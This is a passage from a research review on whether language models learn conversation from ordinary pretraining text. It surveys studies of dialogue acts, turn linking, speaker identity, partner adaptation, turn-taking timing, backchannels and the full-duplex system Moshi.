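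Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same architecture and the same amount of computation. The model page, talkie-lm's *talkie-1930-13b*, offers the twin for controlled comparisons. Giving both base models the same dialogue prompt would be an obvious next test, but a difference between them could have many causes besides how much conversation their training text contains. For example, the old text is full of scanning errors. In separate experiments, models trained on uncorrected scans learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 percent.

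### Llamalogue, a model trained only on dialogue

The opposite test is to train a model only on conversation. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained llamalogue, a model with 135 million parameters, on 10 million words of conversation between young children and their caregivers. Each training example was three consecutive turns with speaker labels. They entered the model in BabyLM, a competition to train language models on roughly as much language as a child encounters.

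Padovani and colleagues tested whether llamalogue had learned how turns fit together by pairing a caregiver's utterance with either the child's real answer or a random child utterance of the same length. They removed cases where the child repeated the caregiver's words, so the model couldn't succeed just by matching vocabulary. The model was correct if it gave the real answer a higher probability than the random one, so guessing would score 50 percent.

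They compared it with the competition organisers' baseline, which had trained on the full BabyLM collection.

| Test | Llamalogue | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Real or random answer (same number of words) | 64.3 | 58.1 |
| Real or random answer (same number of tokens) | 63.8 | 57.9 |
| BLiMP (grammatical or ungrammatical sentence) | 56.05 | 72.16 |
| Zorro (grammar, using words from children's conversations) | 65.5 | 77.7 |
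| Real or invented word | 40.3 | 57.2 |
| GLUE and SuperGLUE (language understanding, after fine-tuning) | 51.82 | 67.91 |
| Entity tracking (following changes to objects) | 30.66 | 28.06 |

Llamalogue's six-point lead on answers is too large to be chance, given about 8,000 test pairs. But the test conversations came from the same source as its training data, while only about 30 percent of the standard BabyLM collection is speech to children. The lead may therefore come from learning how small children talk rather than from learning more about conversation in general.

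Llamalogue's poor grammar scores are just as hard to interpret. Speech to children has a small vocabulary and many fragments, so a model trained on conversations between adults might do better. Restricting the vocabulary helped, but llamalogue still trailed the baseline by 12 points on Zorro. The safest conclusion is that the model learned something from this kind of dialogue about which answers fit, but much less about the language as a whole.

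Padovani and colleagues then used preference training to favour fitting answers over random ones. With 18,000 real exchanges, the score on pairs with the same number of words rose to 68.4. When a modern model, Llama 3.2, wrote the fitting answers instead, the score reached only 64.9. The artificial answers didn't match the random ones in length, so the trained model may have learned to rely on length instead of fit. The lower score could also mean that artificial conversation is a poor substitute for real conversation, which would matter as more of the web comes from chatbots.

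Training on mixed text has its own problems at this scale. In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on 100 million words from the BabyLM collection and asked it what it liked to do in summer. Its output began "What's the matter?" and continued with lines that could have come from a film. Most of them were grammatical and they sounded like people talking, but they didn't answer the question.

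### An experiment that would isolate conversation

Talkie and llamalogue each differ from their comparison models in too many ways. A better experiment would change only the amount of conversation in pretraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) trains models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters on C4, then compares adding instruction data with continuing on C4 for the same number of tokens. Researchers could use the same design with conversations instead of instructions. But C4 is web text, so both versions would already have seen some conversation, and the comparison could only measure the effect of adding more.

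To find out whether a model needs any conversation in its training text, researchers would have to filter that text before training. They could take web pages and books from before 2022 and train several models on the same number of tokens, with conversation making up 0, 1, 10 or 50 percent and other text on similar subjects making up the rest. Labelled transcripts and forum threads are fairly easy to find and remove. Dialogue in novels is harder to find and remove, and removing the novels entirely would also remove much of what a model can learn about people.

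Another model should be trained on the same conversations with the turns in random order. The training data would contain the same informal language, but replies would no longer follow the turns they answer. If this model did as well as the one trained on intact conversations, the benefit would come from style and vocabulary, not from learning how people respond to each other.

Each model would then hold conversations using the same prompt, and again after the same small amount of fine-tuning, and people would judge the replies. The test should use a kind of conversation that none of the models had trained on. The models would also need to be large enough to use a prompt, which makes the experiment expensive.

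If the model trained on no conversation did as well as the others, conversational ability would come from language in general. If performance improved steadily as the share of conversation rose to 50 percent, that would favour training on dialogue. If most of the improvement came with the first 1 percent, ordinary web text would already contain enough conversation, and more dialogue of the same kind would add little. The tie between the two versions of Gopher fits the last possibility best, because the model had probably seen about a billion tokens of interviews before the extra tuning.

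## What models without dialogue training know about how turns fit together

A chatbot can seem to follow a conversation just by staying on topic. If someone asks when the library closes, a reply about opening hours will look sensible even if the model has learned nothing about how answers follow questions. The tie between the two versions of Gopher doesn't show whether either had learned this, because people judged whole replies. Other researchers have tested narrower kinds of knowledge, such as whether a model can tell what a turn does, which part of it calls for a response and who is speaking.

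Many of these tests used models from 2018 to 2020 with at most a few hundred million parameters. Some, including BERT, learn by filling in hidden words using the words on both sides, and don't write text from left to right. Tests of these older models can show what ordinary text teaches a network about conversation, but a large base model may have learned much more. Only the tests of main points and asides, and some of the repetition tests, compare recent base models with their instruction-tuned versions.

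### Three ways to test for conversational knowledge

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal states. The researcher freezes the model's weights, runs text through it, and trains the classifier to identify something from the resulting states, such as whether a turn is a question. If the classifier succeeds on new text, the states contain the necessary information. But the model may not use that information when it replies. The classifier may also have learned the task itself, using the states as little more than a record of the words.

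A simple baseline shows how serious this second problem can be. In *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding*, Saleh, Deutsch and colleagues (2020) probed small models on eight tasks, including recognising a speaker's intent and spotting contradictions between turns. Their best model, trained on Wikipedia and then on everyday dialogues, averaged 75.9 percent. A classifier given only averaged word vectors, which ignore word order within a turn, scored 74.5 percent. Nearly all of the probe's success could therefore have come from information about which words appeared.

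A minimal-pair test compares the probabilities a model gives to two replies that differ in one respect, so it needs no classifier. Suppose Marco says, "The nurse, who has interest in French cuisine, adopted a rescue dog," and Ellie begins her reply with "No, he". Continuing with "did not" would deny the main point, the adoption, while "does not" would deny the aside about food, which would be odd.

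Suppose a model passes the first item by giving "did" a probability of 0.30 and "does" a probability of 0.10. It might favour "did" in any sentence, so we also need to test it on the reverse, "The nurse, who adopted a rescue dog, has interest in French cuisine," where "does" denies the main point. If the model gives "did" 0.24 and "does" 0.16 here, it fails, and its score over the two items is 50 percent, the same as guessing.

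The probabilities contain more information than the score. The model prefers "did" by log₂(0.30/0.10) ≈ 1.58 bits in the first sentence and log₂(0.24/0.16) ≈ 0.58 bits in the second. The average, about 1.08 bits, is its general preference for "did". Half the difference, 0.5 bits, is the effect of which clause carries the main point. This model is sensitive to sentence structure, but that effect is smaller than its general preference for "did".

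The third method measures surprisal in real or altered conversations. If a turn becomes more surprising when it follows the wrong turn or comes from the wrong speaker, the model has used that part of the context. But this doesn't show what information the model used, because a turn about dogs is easier to predict after another turn about dogs, whether or not the second answers the first.

Saleh and colleagues' study also suggests that a model can have low perplexity without learning much about how turns fit together. They trained one small model on conversations in their original order and another on the same conversations with the turns shuffled, a small version of the experiment proposed at the end of the last section. Shuffling raised perplexity only from 27.2 to 29.0. Both models were recurrent networks, an older design, with about 14 million parameters, and shuffling might raise a large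 transformer's perplexity more. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about OPT-175B's low perplexity on small talk, which may owe a lot to familiar topics and style.

### Recognising what a turn does

A dialogue act is what an utterance does in a conversation, such as asking a question, giving an opinion or acknowledging what someone said. In *Large-scale text pre-training helps with dialogue act recognition*, Noble and Maraev (2021) tested how well BERT, which learned from books and an encyclopedia, helps recognize these acts. They used Switchboard, a collection of recorded phone conversations, with 42 kinds of act.

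With BERT frozen, the system labelled 55.6 percent of utterances correctly. Fine-tuning BERT on the task raised this to 76.6 percent. A network with the same design but random starting weights reached 73.8 percent after the same fine-tuning, so pretraining added less than three points. Pretraining helped more with rare dialogue acts, probably because the pretraining text included many of the rarer words in them.

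The frozen system performed badly because it chose one of the two most frequent acts 86 percent of the time, although they made up only 51 percent of the data. Noble and Maraev conclude that BERT's representations fundamentally lack information that matters in dialogue. This slightly overstates the result, because BERT received one utterance at a time and a small additional network had to learn how the utterances followed one another. The test shows that BERT represented isolated utterances poorly for this purpose, but not what it could have done with a whole conversation.

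Noble and Maraev also gave BERT more pretraining on dialogue before the task, which was a useful addition to fine-tuning on labelled examples but a poor substitute for it. Film subtitles, the largest collection at 350 million tokens, raised the frozen system's accuracy by only two points, and the smaller collections of real speech lowered it. With fine-tuning, extra pretraining on phone calls and meetings raised the average score across acts, which counts rare and common acts equally, from 36.8 to 47.8.

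Labelling dialogue acts is still not easy for larger models. In *Do LLMs Understand Dialogues?*, Qamar, Tong and Huang gave several models definitions of the acts and four worked examples. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 correctly labelled 40.0 percent of utterances in Switchboard and 31.3 percent in a collection of real meetings. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT about 560 times smaller than Llama, scored 72.2 and 64.2 percent after fine-tuning.

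Part of this gap comes from the labels, because the meeting data has 50 of them and a fine-tuned model can learn the annotators' conventions from thousands of examples. Some acts also look identical in a transcript. A "yeah" that agrees and a "yeah" that only signals attention may differ only in sound. Giving GPT-4 the recordings as well as the transcript raised its accuracy on the meetings from 31.4 to 41.8 percent.

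Qamar and colleagues therefore tried simpler questions, such as whether an utterance relates to something already said or to what comes next. Llama answered 58.4 percent of these correctly, while a few hand-written rules got 67.1 percent right. The rules scored 83.6 percent on whether a speaker was taking, keeping or not taking the floor, compared with Llama's 72.7 percent. The second comparison is rather unfair, because Qamar and colleagues derived the correct answers largely from the order of speakers, which the rules also used.

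Their comparison with people is more convincing. Two untrained annotators agreed with the official answers much more often than Llama did. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the annotators averaged 0.70 on the floor question and 0.65 on the other, while Llama scored 0.48 and 0.36. Unfamiliar labels can't fully explain Llama's lower scores, since the labels were unfamiliar to the annotators too.

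All the large models in this study were instruction-tuned, so we can't infer much from it about base models. It does show that these models did not label conversation well even after post-training. But labelling conversation is a different skill from taking part in it, and a model may answer a question properly even if it would fail to classify it as a question.

### Answering the main point

Linguists call the main point of an utterance its "at-issue" content. The nurse example comes from a test of whether models respond to this content. Kim, Yu and Ettinger (2022) wrote 300 such sentences for *No, they did not*. They paired six verbs, including "did" and "does", in every order, so that each verb was the right choice equally often. They tested BERT, four related models and DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2.

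All six models favoured denying the main clause more often than chance. BERT and RoBERTa did so almost every time, compared with about three-quarters of the time for people in an earlier experiment. These results may not reflect a success for pretraining on ordinary text, because the main clause also ended the sentence, so a model could pass by copying the last verb. Kim and colleagues found that the other models' choices depended heavily on which verbs were used.

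People can properly object to an aside if they signal that they are interrupting the main discussion, for instance with "Hey, wait a minute." In the earlier experiment, 77 percent of people chose this kind of opening over a plain rejection when denying an aside. The six models always gave "No" a higher probability than "Wait no", whichever clause the reply denied. When the reply began with "Wait no", most models became slightly less likely to deny the main clause.

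Kim and Misra (2025), in *Hey, wait a minute*, returned to the question with ten newer models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and of four sizes of Qwen2.5. This time they had the models write the replies instead of writing them themselves. For example, they split "The librarian, who likes pasta, is famous!" into a statement about pasta and a statement about fame, and the model wrote ten replies to each. They then scored the replies as responses to the original sentence and counted how often, across all 100 pairings, a reply about fame had a higher probability per token than a reply about pasta.

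A second version of the test used "The librarian likes pasta and is famous", in which both statements are main points, to rule out copying from the end of the sentence. The models preferred the second statement more strongly in the original sentence than in this one. This is good evidence that base models of moderate size distinguish a main point from an aside, which the 2022 study could not establish. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

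Instruction tuning made the preference stronger. However, Kim and Misra gave the tuned models a chat template and the base models a plain two-speaker conversation, and they scored each model on replies it had written itself. The difference in format or in replies could account for part of the increase.

Instruction tuning gave no detectable advantage in the second experiment, which compared replies that began "Hey, wait a minute" with replies that began "No, that's not true!" In both base and instruction-tuned models, "Hey, wait a minute" reduced the preference for the main point, but only in sentences that contained an aside. The models still tended to address the main point, whereas people often switch to the aside. Base models had therefore learned at least the direction in which this opening shifts replies, which is a fairly subtle pattern, but post-training hadn't made the shift as strong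 as it is in people.

### Linking a turn to what came before

In a group chat, a message often answers something said several messages earlier. *Discourse Structure Extraction from Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models in Dialogues* (Li, Huber and colleagues, 2023) looks for these links in BART, a model trained to restore damaged text. The study uses chat between players of an online game, annotated to show which message each reply responds to.

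Li and colleagues' method relies on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token's representation in a transformer draws on every other token. BART's encoder, the part that processes the input text, has 192 attention heads, each of which computes attention separately. For a given head, they averaged the attention between all the tokens of two utterances to get one number for the strength of the link. They then linked each utterance after the first to an earlier one, choosing the set of links with the greatest total strength.

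The best BART attention head chosen without labelled data scored 56.6 at finding links between utterances, where 100 means finding every link and no false ones. Linking each utterance to the one before it scored 56.8. Training BART to reorder shuffled dialogues raised the head's score to 57.2, and using a few dozen labelled dialogues to choose the head raised it to 59.3. A system trained on the labelled links scored 73.8.

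BART's attention therefore revealed very little beyond what a trivial rule did. This is weak evidence that BART lacks the information, because a model can spread information over many heads or store it elsewhere. Training on conversation didn't obviously help. In preliminary tests, BART, which had no special training on dialogue, did better than DialoGPT and another model pretrained on conversations.

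Asking a large model directly produced similar results. In Qamar and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 was given an utterance from a meeting and the ten before it, and picked exactly the right set of linked utterances 21 percent of the time. Always choosing the previous utterance was right 17 percent of the time. On a harder version, in which some utterances had no link, people were exactly right 79 percent of the time and Llama 16 percent. Llama did worse the further back the linked utterance was.

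Models seem better at tracking what a conversation is about. *Lost with a Map* (2026) probed eight recent models on MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about tasks such as booking a hotel. Just before each reply, a linear classifier could usually identify which service the user was discussing, scoring between 0.93 and 0.98 out of 1. It could also identify most of the details the user had restricted, such as price or area. It did better than a classifier trained with shuffled labels, a control for the probe learning the task itself.

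The exact values were much harder to recover. When the user named one, the classifier could identify it from the model's states at that point at least 96 percent of the time. Three turns later, just before the reply, it succeeded only 18 to 31 percent of the time. The values may still have been available to the models, because a transformer can look back at the user's original words without copying every value forward. A probe of the states just before the reply can miss information stored earlier in the dialogue.

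### Choosing the real next turn

Response selection combines several of these skills. Given a few turns of a conversation, the model has to pick the real next turn from ten candidates, nine of which come from elsewhere. Guessing would succeed 10 percent of the time. Wallbridge, Bell and Lai (2023), in *Do dialogue representations align with perception?*, used Switchboard to measure how much of this ability comes from pretraining.

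They tested BERT and SBERT, a version of BERT trained further to give sentences with similar meanings similar representations. The models processed the context and the candidate reply either separately or together. When processing them together, some versions also received a special token at each change of speaker. The table gives the percentage of correct choices with the more powerful of two classifiers.

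| Model and input | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, context and reply separately | 21.2 | 31.6 |
| BERT, together, with speaker-change tokens | 34.6 | 67.3 |
| SBERT, context and reply separately | 45.5 | 50.7 |
| SBERT, together, without speaker-change tokens | 30.7 | 47.2 |
| SBERT, together, with speaker-change tokens | 30.6 | 61.2 |

Every frozen model beat chance, so pretraining had supplied something useful. Wallbridge and colleagues report that reading the context and reply together, marking the turns and fine-tuning all increased accuracy by more than 30 points. Fine-tuning alone did this for BERT, but SBERT needed both turn tokens and fine-tuning to gain 30 points. Marking the turns added only 14 points to fine-tuned SBERT and nothing to frozen SBERT, which had not been trained to use the turn token.

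The study also shows how much a probe's result can depend on the probe. When frozen SBERT read the context and reply separately, the simpler, linear classifier scored 10.2 percent, no better than chance, while the more powerful one scored 45.5 percent from exactly the same states. The reason is mathematical. If c represents the context and r the reply, a linear classifier computes

score = a · c + b · r

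where a and b are the weights it has learned. For any one conversation, a · c is the same for all ten candidates, so the ranking depends only on the replies and ignores the context completely. The low score therefore says nothing about SBERT's knowledge. But the high score doesn't show that SBERT had worked out which reply fitted, since the classifier had to make the comparison.

Topic also explains a lot of the success. Choosing the reply whose SBERT representation was closest to the context's was correct 48.0 percent of the time, without any training on Switchboard. Fine-tuned BERT's much higher score of 67.3 percent suggests that it learned more than similarity of meaning, but it learned this from phone conversations like those in the test.

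Wallbridge and colleagues call another fine-tuned BERT model "superhuman" because it picked the real turn 90 percent of the time, while people's average ratings picked it 70 percent of the time. The comparison used only ten conversations, so the model got nine right and people got seven. In two of the three that people missed, they rated a reply such as "mhm" or "yeah" highest, which would have been natural.

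Wallbridge and colleagues ranked the replies by surprisal using TurnGPT, a version of GPT-2 they had fine-tuned on the same phone conversations, and got only three or four right. TurnGPT had learned to predict words, and a common reply can have lower surprisal than the real one no matter how well the real one fits.

### Who is speaking

The same words can make sense from one speaker and seem strange from another. Someone who asks, "Why'd you turn off the AC?" might add "I'm hot", and the other person might answer "Sam did". If they swap those lines, the conversation becomes hard to follow. In *Can language models trained on written monologue learn to predict spoken dialogue?*, Umair, Mertens and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 and TurnGPT distinguish between these cases.

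They fine-tuned both models on transcripts of either five or 28 conversations between students, each about 25 minutes long. They then measured the total surprisal of two-syllable second turns. An earlier experiment had shown that people notice who is speaking. Listeners who had to press a button when they expected a turn to end were less accurate when the wrong person spoke the words.

When the speaker changed, GPT-2 assigned a higher probability to turns that suited the new speaker than to turns that didn't. When the first speaker continued, the pattern reversed, though the evidence for the reversal was very weak. Umair and colleagues conclude that the models could use a speaker's identity only when the speaker changed.

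Even that may be too generous, because within each condition the suitable and unsuitable turns contained different words. We can compare the same words from each speaker by rearranging the averages for GPT-2.

| Second turn | First speaker continues | Other speaker replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suits the first speaker (such as "I'm hot") | 26.88 | 25.97 |
| Suits the other speaker (such as "Sam did") | 25.81 | 24.82 |

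Both kinds of turn had higher surprisal when the first speaker continued, by 0.91 for the first kind and 0.99 for the second. If GPT-2 had learned who was likely to say what, the surprisal of "I'm hot" would have been lower in that case. The model seems to have learned mainly that turns are easier to predict after a change of speaker. About 80 percent of the turns in its fine-tuning data followed such a change, and Umair and colleagues acknowledge that this imbalance may have affected the results.

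TurnGPT has a separate embedding for each speaker, much like TransferTransfo, but it distinguished suitable from unsuitable turns even less than GPT-2 did. Its surprisal also did not match listeners' behaviour. They pressed a button slightly earlier for turns with higher surprisal, the opposite of what Umair and colleagues had expected, although button-press timing is only an indirect measure of how predictable the words were.

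GPT-2, a model from 2019, clearly failed this two-turn test after a small amount of fine-tuning, but we can't assume that a base model from 2026 would fail too. Gopher already replied in the right role for most of a conversation, which would have been difficult without some use of the speaker labels. Running the same test on a recent base model would take little effort and give much better evidence about whether speaker identity still needs special training.

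### Repeating and adapting to a partner

People in conversation pick up each other's words and phrases. Developers often treat repetition as a fault in generated text, so a model could easily be fluent without doing this. *Attribution and Alignment* (Molnar, Jumelet and colleagues, 2023) compared human turns with those of GPT-2, OPT and DialoGPT in Switchboard and in Map Task, a set of conversations in which one person guides another along a route on a map.

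The human speakers reused phrases they shared with their partner more than other phrases, mostly within a few turns. Before fine-tuning, the models only partly matched this pattern. Fine-tuning on the transcripts brought them closer, but differences remained. For example, longer shared phrases were more likely to recur in human speech, whereas the models mainly repeated phrases that had already occurred often.

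Before fine-tuning, DialoGPT, the only one of the three models built for dialogue, had a perplexity of 6,935 on Switchboard, compared with 15.1 for GPT-2 and 37.5 for OPT. After fine-tuning, it had the lowest perplexity of the three, at 10.9. The most likely explanation for its high initial perplexity is that Molnar and colleagues marked each turn with a label such as "A:", which DialoGPT would rarely have seen in its Reddit training. General pretraining had prepared GPT-2 much better for an unfamiliar transcript format.

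Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, studied adaptation in newer models, with 16 versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3, half of them base models. Each model took over one speaker's part in everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews. One measure of adaptation compares the lengths of neighbouring turns:

similarity = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

If the user's turn has 12 words and the reply has 8, their similarity in length is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8. Other measures cover shared names, new words and the use of small grammatical words such as pronouns.

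The models' replies nearly always matched the previous turn more closely than a randomly chosen turn did. The models often adapted too much. In 79 percent of the comparisons, their replies contained a smaller share of new words than the human replies they replaced. Base models generally adapted more than instruction-tuned ones, so the tuned models were closer to people on most measures. The exception was names, which base models repeated about as often as people did and tuned models repeated too often.

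*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* reanalyzes the everyday dialogues and finds that all eight instruction-tuned models shared more grammatical patterns with the previous turn than their base versions did. This appears to contradict the earlier finding, but a reply with more grammatical structure has more chances to match the previous turn. Among replies with the same number of distinct patterns, the odds of reusing one from the previous turn were about 40 percent lower for the tuned models. Both studies therefore suggest that base models adapt more readily to the person they are talking to, once we account for how much the models write.

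Four of the eight base models were statistically indistinguishable from people in raw grammatical overlap, and the other four overlapped more than people did. All 16 models also shared more grammar with the real previous turn than with a human turn from another conversation. This control rules out common patterns as the only explanation, but it can't separate a response to the partner's grammar from the effect of a shared topic, since two turns about last night's party will both tend to use the past tense.

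A base model's adaptation is also weaker evidence of conversational knowledge than it might seem, because next-token prediction trains a model to continue the style and vocabulary of any text. A model continuing a recipe reuses earlier words for much the same reason. Blevins and colleagues found that models copied excessively, which fits this explanation better than the idea that the models had learned how far people adapt to each other.

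## Timing, backchannels and other features of spoken conversation

A transcript of Mara's phone call shows roughly where Joel said "mhm" but not exactly when, and novels and forum threads rarely include such responses at all. If a language model needs special training for any part of conversation, it should be for timing and backchannels, because ordinary text contains so little information about them.

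### What a spoken system has to decide

A text chatbot can start its reply when the user presses Enter. A voice assistant has no such signal, so many just wait until the user has been silent for a set time. As Arora, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Talking Turns*, this works badly because people tend to pause longer within their own turns than between turns. A short wait cuts off users who are still thinking, and a longer one delays every reply. People can usually tell when a turn is about to end, and they leave only about 200 milliseconds before the next one.

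While the user is talking, a spoken system has to keep choosing whether to listen, give a backchannel or start speaking. While the system is talking, it has to make clear whether it has finished and decide what to do if the user interrupts. An "uh-huh" from the user usually means the system should continue, while "no, wait" means it should stop.

Words alone carry some of the information these decisions need. *Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking* (Umair and de Ruiter, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which listeners could predict the ends of turns accurately when the speech was flattened to a monotone. They did worse when they could hear the intonation but couldn't make out the words.

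### TurnGPT and the chances nobody took

In *TurnGPT*, Ekstedt and Skantze (2020) fine-tuned GPT-2 on written and spoken dialogue to predict speaker changes. They used special tokens to identify the speakers and mark the end of each turn, and took the probability of the end-of-turn token after each word as the prediction. The training text had no punctuation, which is absent from speech and would have revealed where many turns ended.

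TurnGPT outperformed two earlier systems, partly by using the preceding conversation. Suppose Joel asks, "Where's the key, and when can I get it?" and Mara replies, "I left it with the neighbour." Her sentence is grammatically complete but answers only half the question, so she will probably go on. Ekstedt and Skantze found that TurnGPT was sensitive to both kinds of completeness.

*Response-conditioned Turn-taking Prediction* (2023) describes an extension in which the model takes the system's planned reply as input and estimates whether this is a good moment to give it.

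However, TurnGPT learns only from places where the speaker changed. In the original call, Joel only said "mhm" after "neighbour", so a transcript doesn't show that he could have taken over. More transcripts of the same kind wouldn't solve this. The model would need data marking where listeners could have taken over, including where they chose not to.

### Asking people and models when they could speak

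In *Large Language Models Know What To Say But Not When To Speak*, Umair, Sarathy and de Ruiter (2024) played 118 listeners 55 turns chosen from recorded conversations between students. The turns averaged about 30 seconds, and about 59 listeners heard each one. Listeners had to say something like "hmm" or "yes" wherever they felt they could respond. A position between two words counted as a transition relevance place if it received more than 30 percent of the responses.

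Umair and colleagues then gave the turns to seven models as text, adding one word at a time and asking at each point whether a listener could speak. The models were GPT-4o and six smaller open models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. One prompt explained the theory of turn-taking, and another repeated the instructions that had been given to the listeners.

GPT-4o did best, but with the listeners' instructions it found only 15 percent of the transition relevance places, and only 15 percent of the positions it chose were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.15 out of 1. No other model scored above 0.07.

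An F1 of 0.07 is only slightly better than a program would get by predicting a transition relevance place after every word. The reported scores imply that about 3 percent of positions were such places, so that program's F1 would be about 0.06, and none of the smaller models did clearly better. The smallest Phi-3 model found 92 percent of the places, but only by predicting one almost everywhere.

Umair and colleagues conclude that pretraining on written text was not enough for this task, though they acknowledge that better prompts might have helped. The models also had only the words, while the listeners heard the voices. As in the tests of labelling dialogue acts, the models answered questions about a conversation instead of continuing it.

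### Finding the same places in a model's continuations

In September 2026, Umair and de Ruiter returned to the same recordings with a method that avoids such questions. First they confirmed that prompting still failed. They tried six instruction-tuned models of up to 72 billion parameters and scored them with F0.5, a relative of F1 that gives precision (P, the share of chosen positions that are correct) more weight than recall (R, the share of correct positions found):

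F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

Precision matters more here because interrupting someone is usually worse than missing a chance to speak. The best score was 0.22. Showing the models the words that actually came next did not reliably help.

Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on labelled positions raised the score to 0.27 at best, and adding more examples lowered it to 0.15. But the training examples came from only about 33 turns, so this is weak evidence against fine-tuning.

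The new method has Llama write 25 continuations of the turn after each word. A second model represents the meaning of each continuation as a list of numbers, and the software calculates how similar each pair is. The uncertainty at that point is

U = −(1/K) Σᵤ log Σᵥ exp(Sᵤᵥ / τ)

Here K is the number of continuations, Sᵤᵥ is the similarity between continuations u and v, and τ controls how much the closest pairs count. Suppose there are two continuations and τ is 1. Each has a similarity of 1 to itself. If their similarity to each other is 0.9, U is −log(e¹ + e⁰·⁹), or about −1.64. If it is 0.1, U rises to about −1.34, because the turn could go in more varied directions.

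The software predicts a transition relevance place wherever U changes much more sharply than it did over the preceding words. After "I left it with the", most continuations might name someone who could look after a key. After "neighbour", Mara could say which neighbour, tell Joel to ring the bell or change the subject, so the continuations might suddenly become more varied.

This method averaged 0.545 across 2,304 combinations of settings, and the lowest score was 0.385. These figures aren't comparable with those from 2024, because Umair and de Ruiter used a looser definition that counted 16 percent of positions as transition relevance places. Always answering yes would score about 0.19 under that definition. The new method clearly improved on that score, whereas prompting barely did.

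In one sense, the model already contained the necessary information, because its weights never changed and the useful signal came from its ordinary predictions of how a turn might continue. When Umair and de Ruiter applied the same detection rule to the model's uncertainty about the next token alone, without the additional information from the meanings of whole continuations, the average score was only 0.32.

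But the model could not use this information by itself to choose when to speak. People had to design the detection rule, and its settings accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the scores. The model was also instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't show that pretraining alone was enough. A base model might do just as well, since it was trained to continue text, and testing one would be easy.

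The method is also far too slow for conversation. Generating 25 continuations took almost ten seconds per word on the researchers' hardware. Generating only two gave nearly the same accuracy, but still takes much more computation than a single prediction.

In *Analysing the role of lexical and temporal information in turn-taking through predictability*, Leishman, Wallbridge and Bell (2026) looked for the point at which words and their timing are no longer enough to predict when a turn will end. They linked two copies of GPT-2, one for each speaker, and fine-tuned the model on transcripts with word timings from a collection of about 14,000 phone calls. In fluent turns, the model tended to predict endings too early. Some of these predictions may have marked places where the listener could have spoken but didn't, which would have counted as wrong in the training data.

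The model recognised real turn endings more easily when the next speaker had already started talking, which doesn't help a system decide whether to start. It also couldn't distinguish supportive overlap, such as finishing someone's sentence, from an attempt to take over. Tone of voice probably conveys much of that difference.

### What fine-tuning does to "uh-huh" and "um"

Backchannels are a particularly good test of dialogue training because people often remove them from written text, along with fillers such as "um". In *Investigating the Representation of Backchannels and Fillers in Fine-tuned Language Models*, researchers fine-tuned BERT, GPT-2, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B on transcripts that included both, with about 150,000 utterances in English and a similar number in Japanese.

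The researchers then collected each model's internal representations of a word such as "yeah" and sorted them into clusters. To measure how distinct the clusters were, they used the silhouette score. For one occurrence of the word, let a be its average distance from the others in its cluster and b its average distance from those in the nearest other cluster. Then

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

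An occurrence with a = 2 and b = 5 scores 0.6, while one equally far from both clusters scores 0. The average score generally rose after fine-tuning, which the researchers take as evidence that the models had learned to distinguish uses of these words.

But a higher silhouette score doesn't show that the clusters match real differences in use, such as the difference between agreeing and merely paying attention. The researchers also calculated the scores on all their conversations, including those used for fine-tuning, and marked each backchannel with a special token that was new to the untuned models. The sharper clusters are therefore weak evidence that the models represented the meaning of backchannels better.

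The models' output is more convincing. Given two turns of a conversation, Llama 3 wrote hardly any backchannels or fillers before fine-tuning, but afterwards it used more of them, and in greater variety. In one example, the untuned model repeated a phrase about "the family that we have now" and then asked for help with a problem. The fine-tuned model had one speaker talk about childhood camping trips and the other reply "uh-huh".

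Fine-tuning changed the model's default behaviour, but a longer transcript in the prompt might have produced some of the same change. Training the model specifically to predict changes of speaker gave no advantage over ordinary next-token training. Learning to write backchannels such as "uh-huh" on their own lines does not teach a model when to say them aloud.

### How Moshi listens and speaks at once

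A full-duplex system can listen and speak at the same time, so it can say "uh-huh" without waiting for the user to finish. Moshi, a full-duplex system that the research lab Kyutai released in 2024, is built on a text model called Helium. According to the slides for Kyutai's *Moshi*, the lab first trained the seven-billion-parameter Helium on text for 500,000 steps, then continued for a million steps on both unlabelled audio and text. Next it added a second audio channel. To approximate separate recordings of each person, it used software that identifies who is speaking at each moment.

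The last stage was fine-tuning on two-channel conversations. The model card *moshika pytorch bf16* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues) lists 20,000 hours of synthetic speech that simulates conversations between Moshi and a user. According to Kyutai (2024), the text model Helium generated scripts for these conversations, so it supplied some of the dialogue data as well as Moshi's starting weights.

Moshi works in steps of 80 milliseconds (*RetroThinker*, 2026). At each step, it takes in the user's audio along with its own speech and text so far. It then predicts one text token, followed by eight audio tokens that together encode the next 80 milliseconds of its voice. The text stays aligned with the sound because each word appears at the step when Moshi says it, and padding tokens fill the steps in between (*TurnGuide*, 2025).

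This format has no turns. To stay silent for two seconds while the user finishes a sentence, Moshi has to predict padding 25 times in a row. To say "mhm" in the middle, it has to predict a word at the right step and then return to padding. *Moshi* (2024) reports a response delay of about 200 milliseconds in practice, close to the usual gap between human speakers.

Moshi therefore treats timing as another kind of next-token prediction. A model can learn from ordinary text, such as Helium's training data, which words might follow "I left it with the", but that text contains no padding, so Moshi had to learn from speech how long to wait before the next word.

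### How well full-duplex systems handle timing

Arora and colleagues compared Moshi with a system made of separate programs that detect silence, transcribe speech, write a reply and read it aloud. Eleven people, mostly the researchers and their colleagues, talked to each system for about four hours in total. Moshi was quicker, with silences between speakers taking up 11.8 percent of its conversations, compared with 32.4 percent for the other system.

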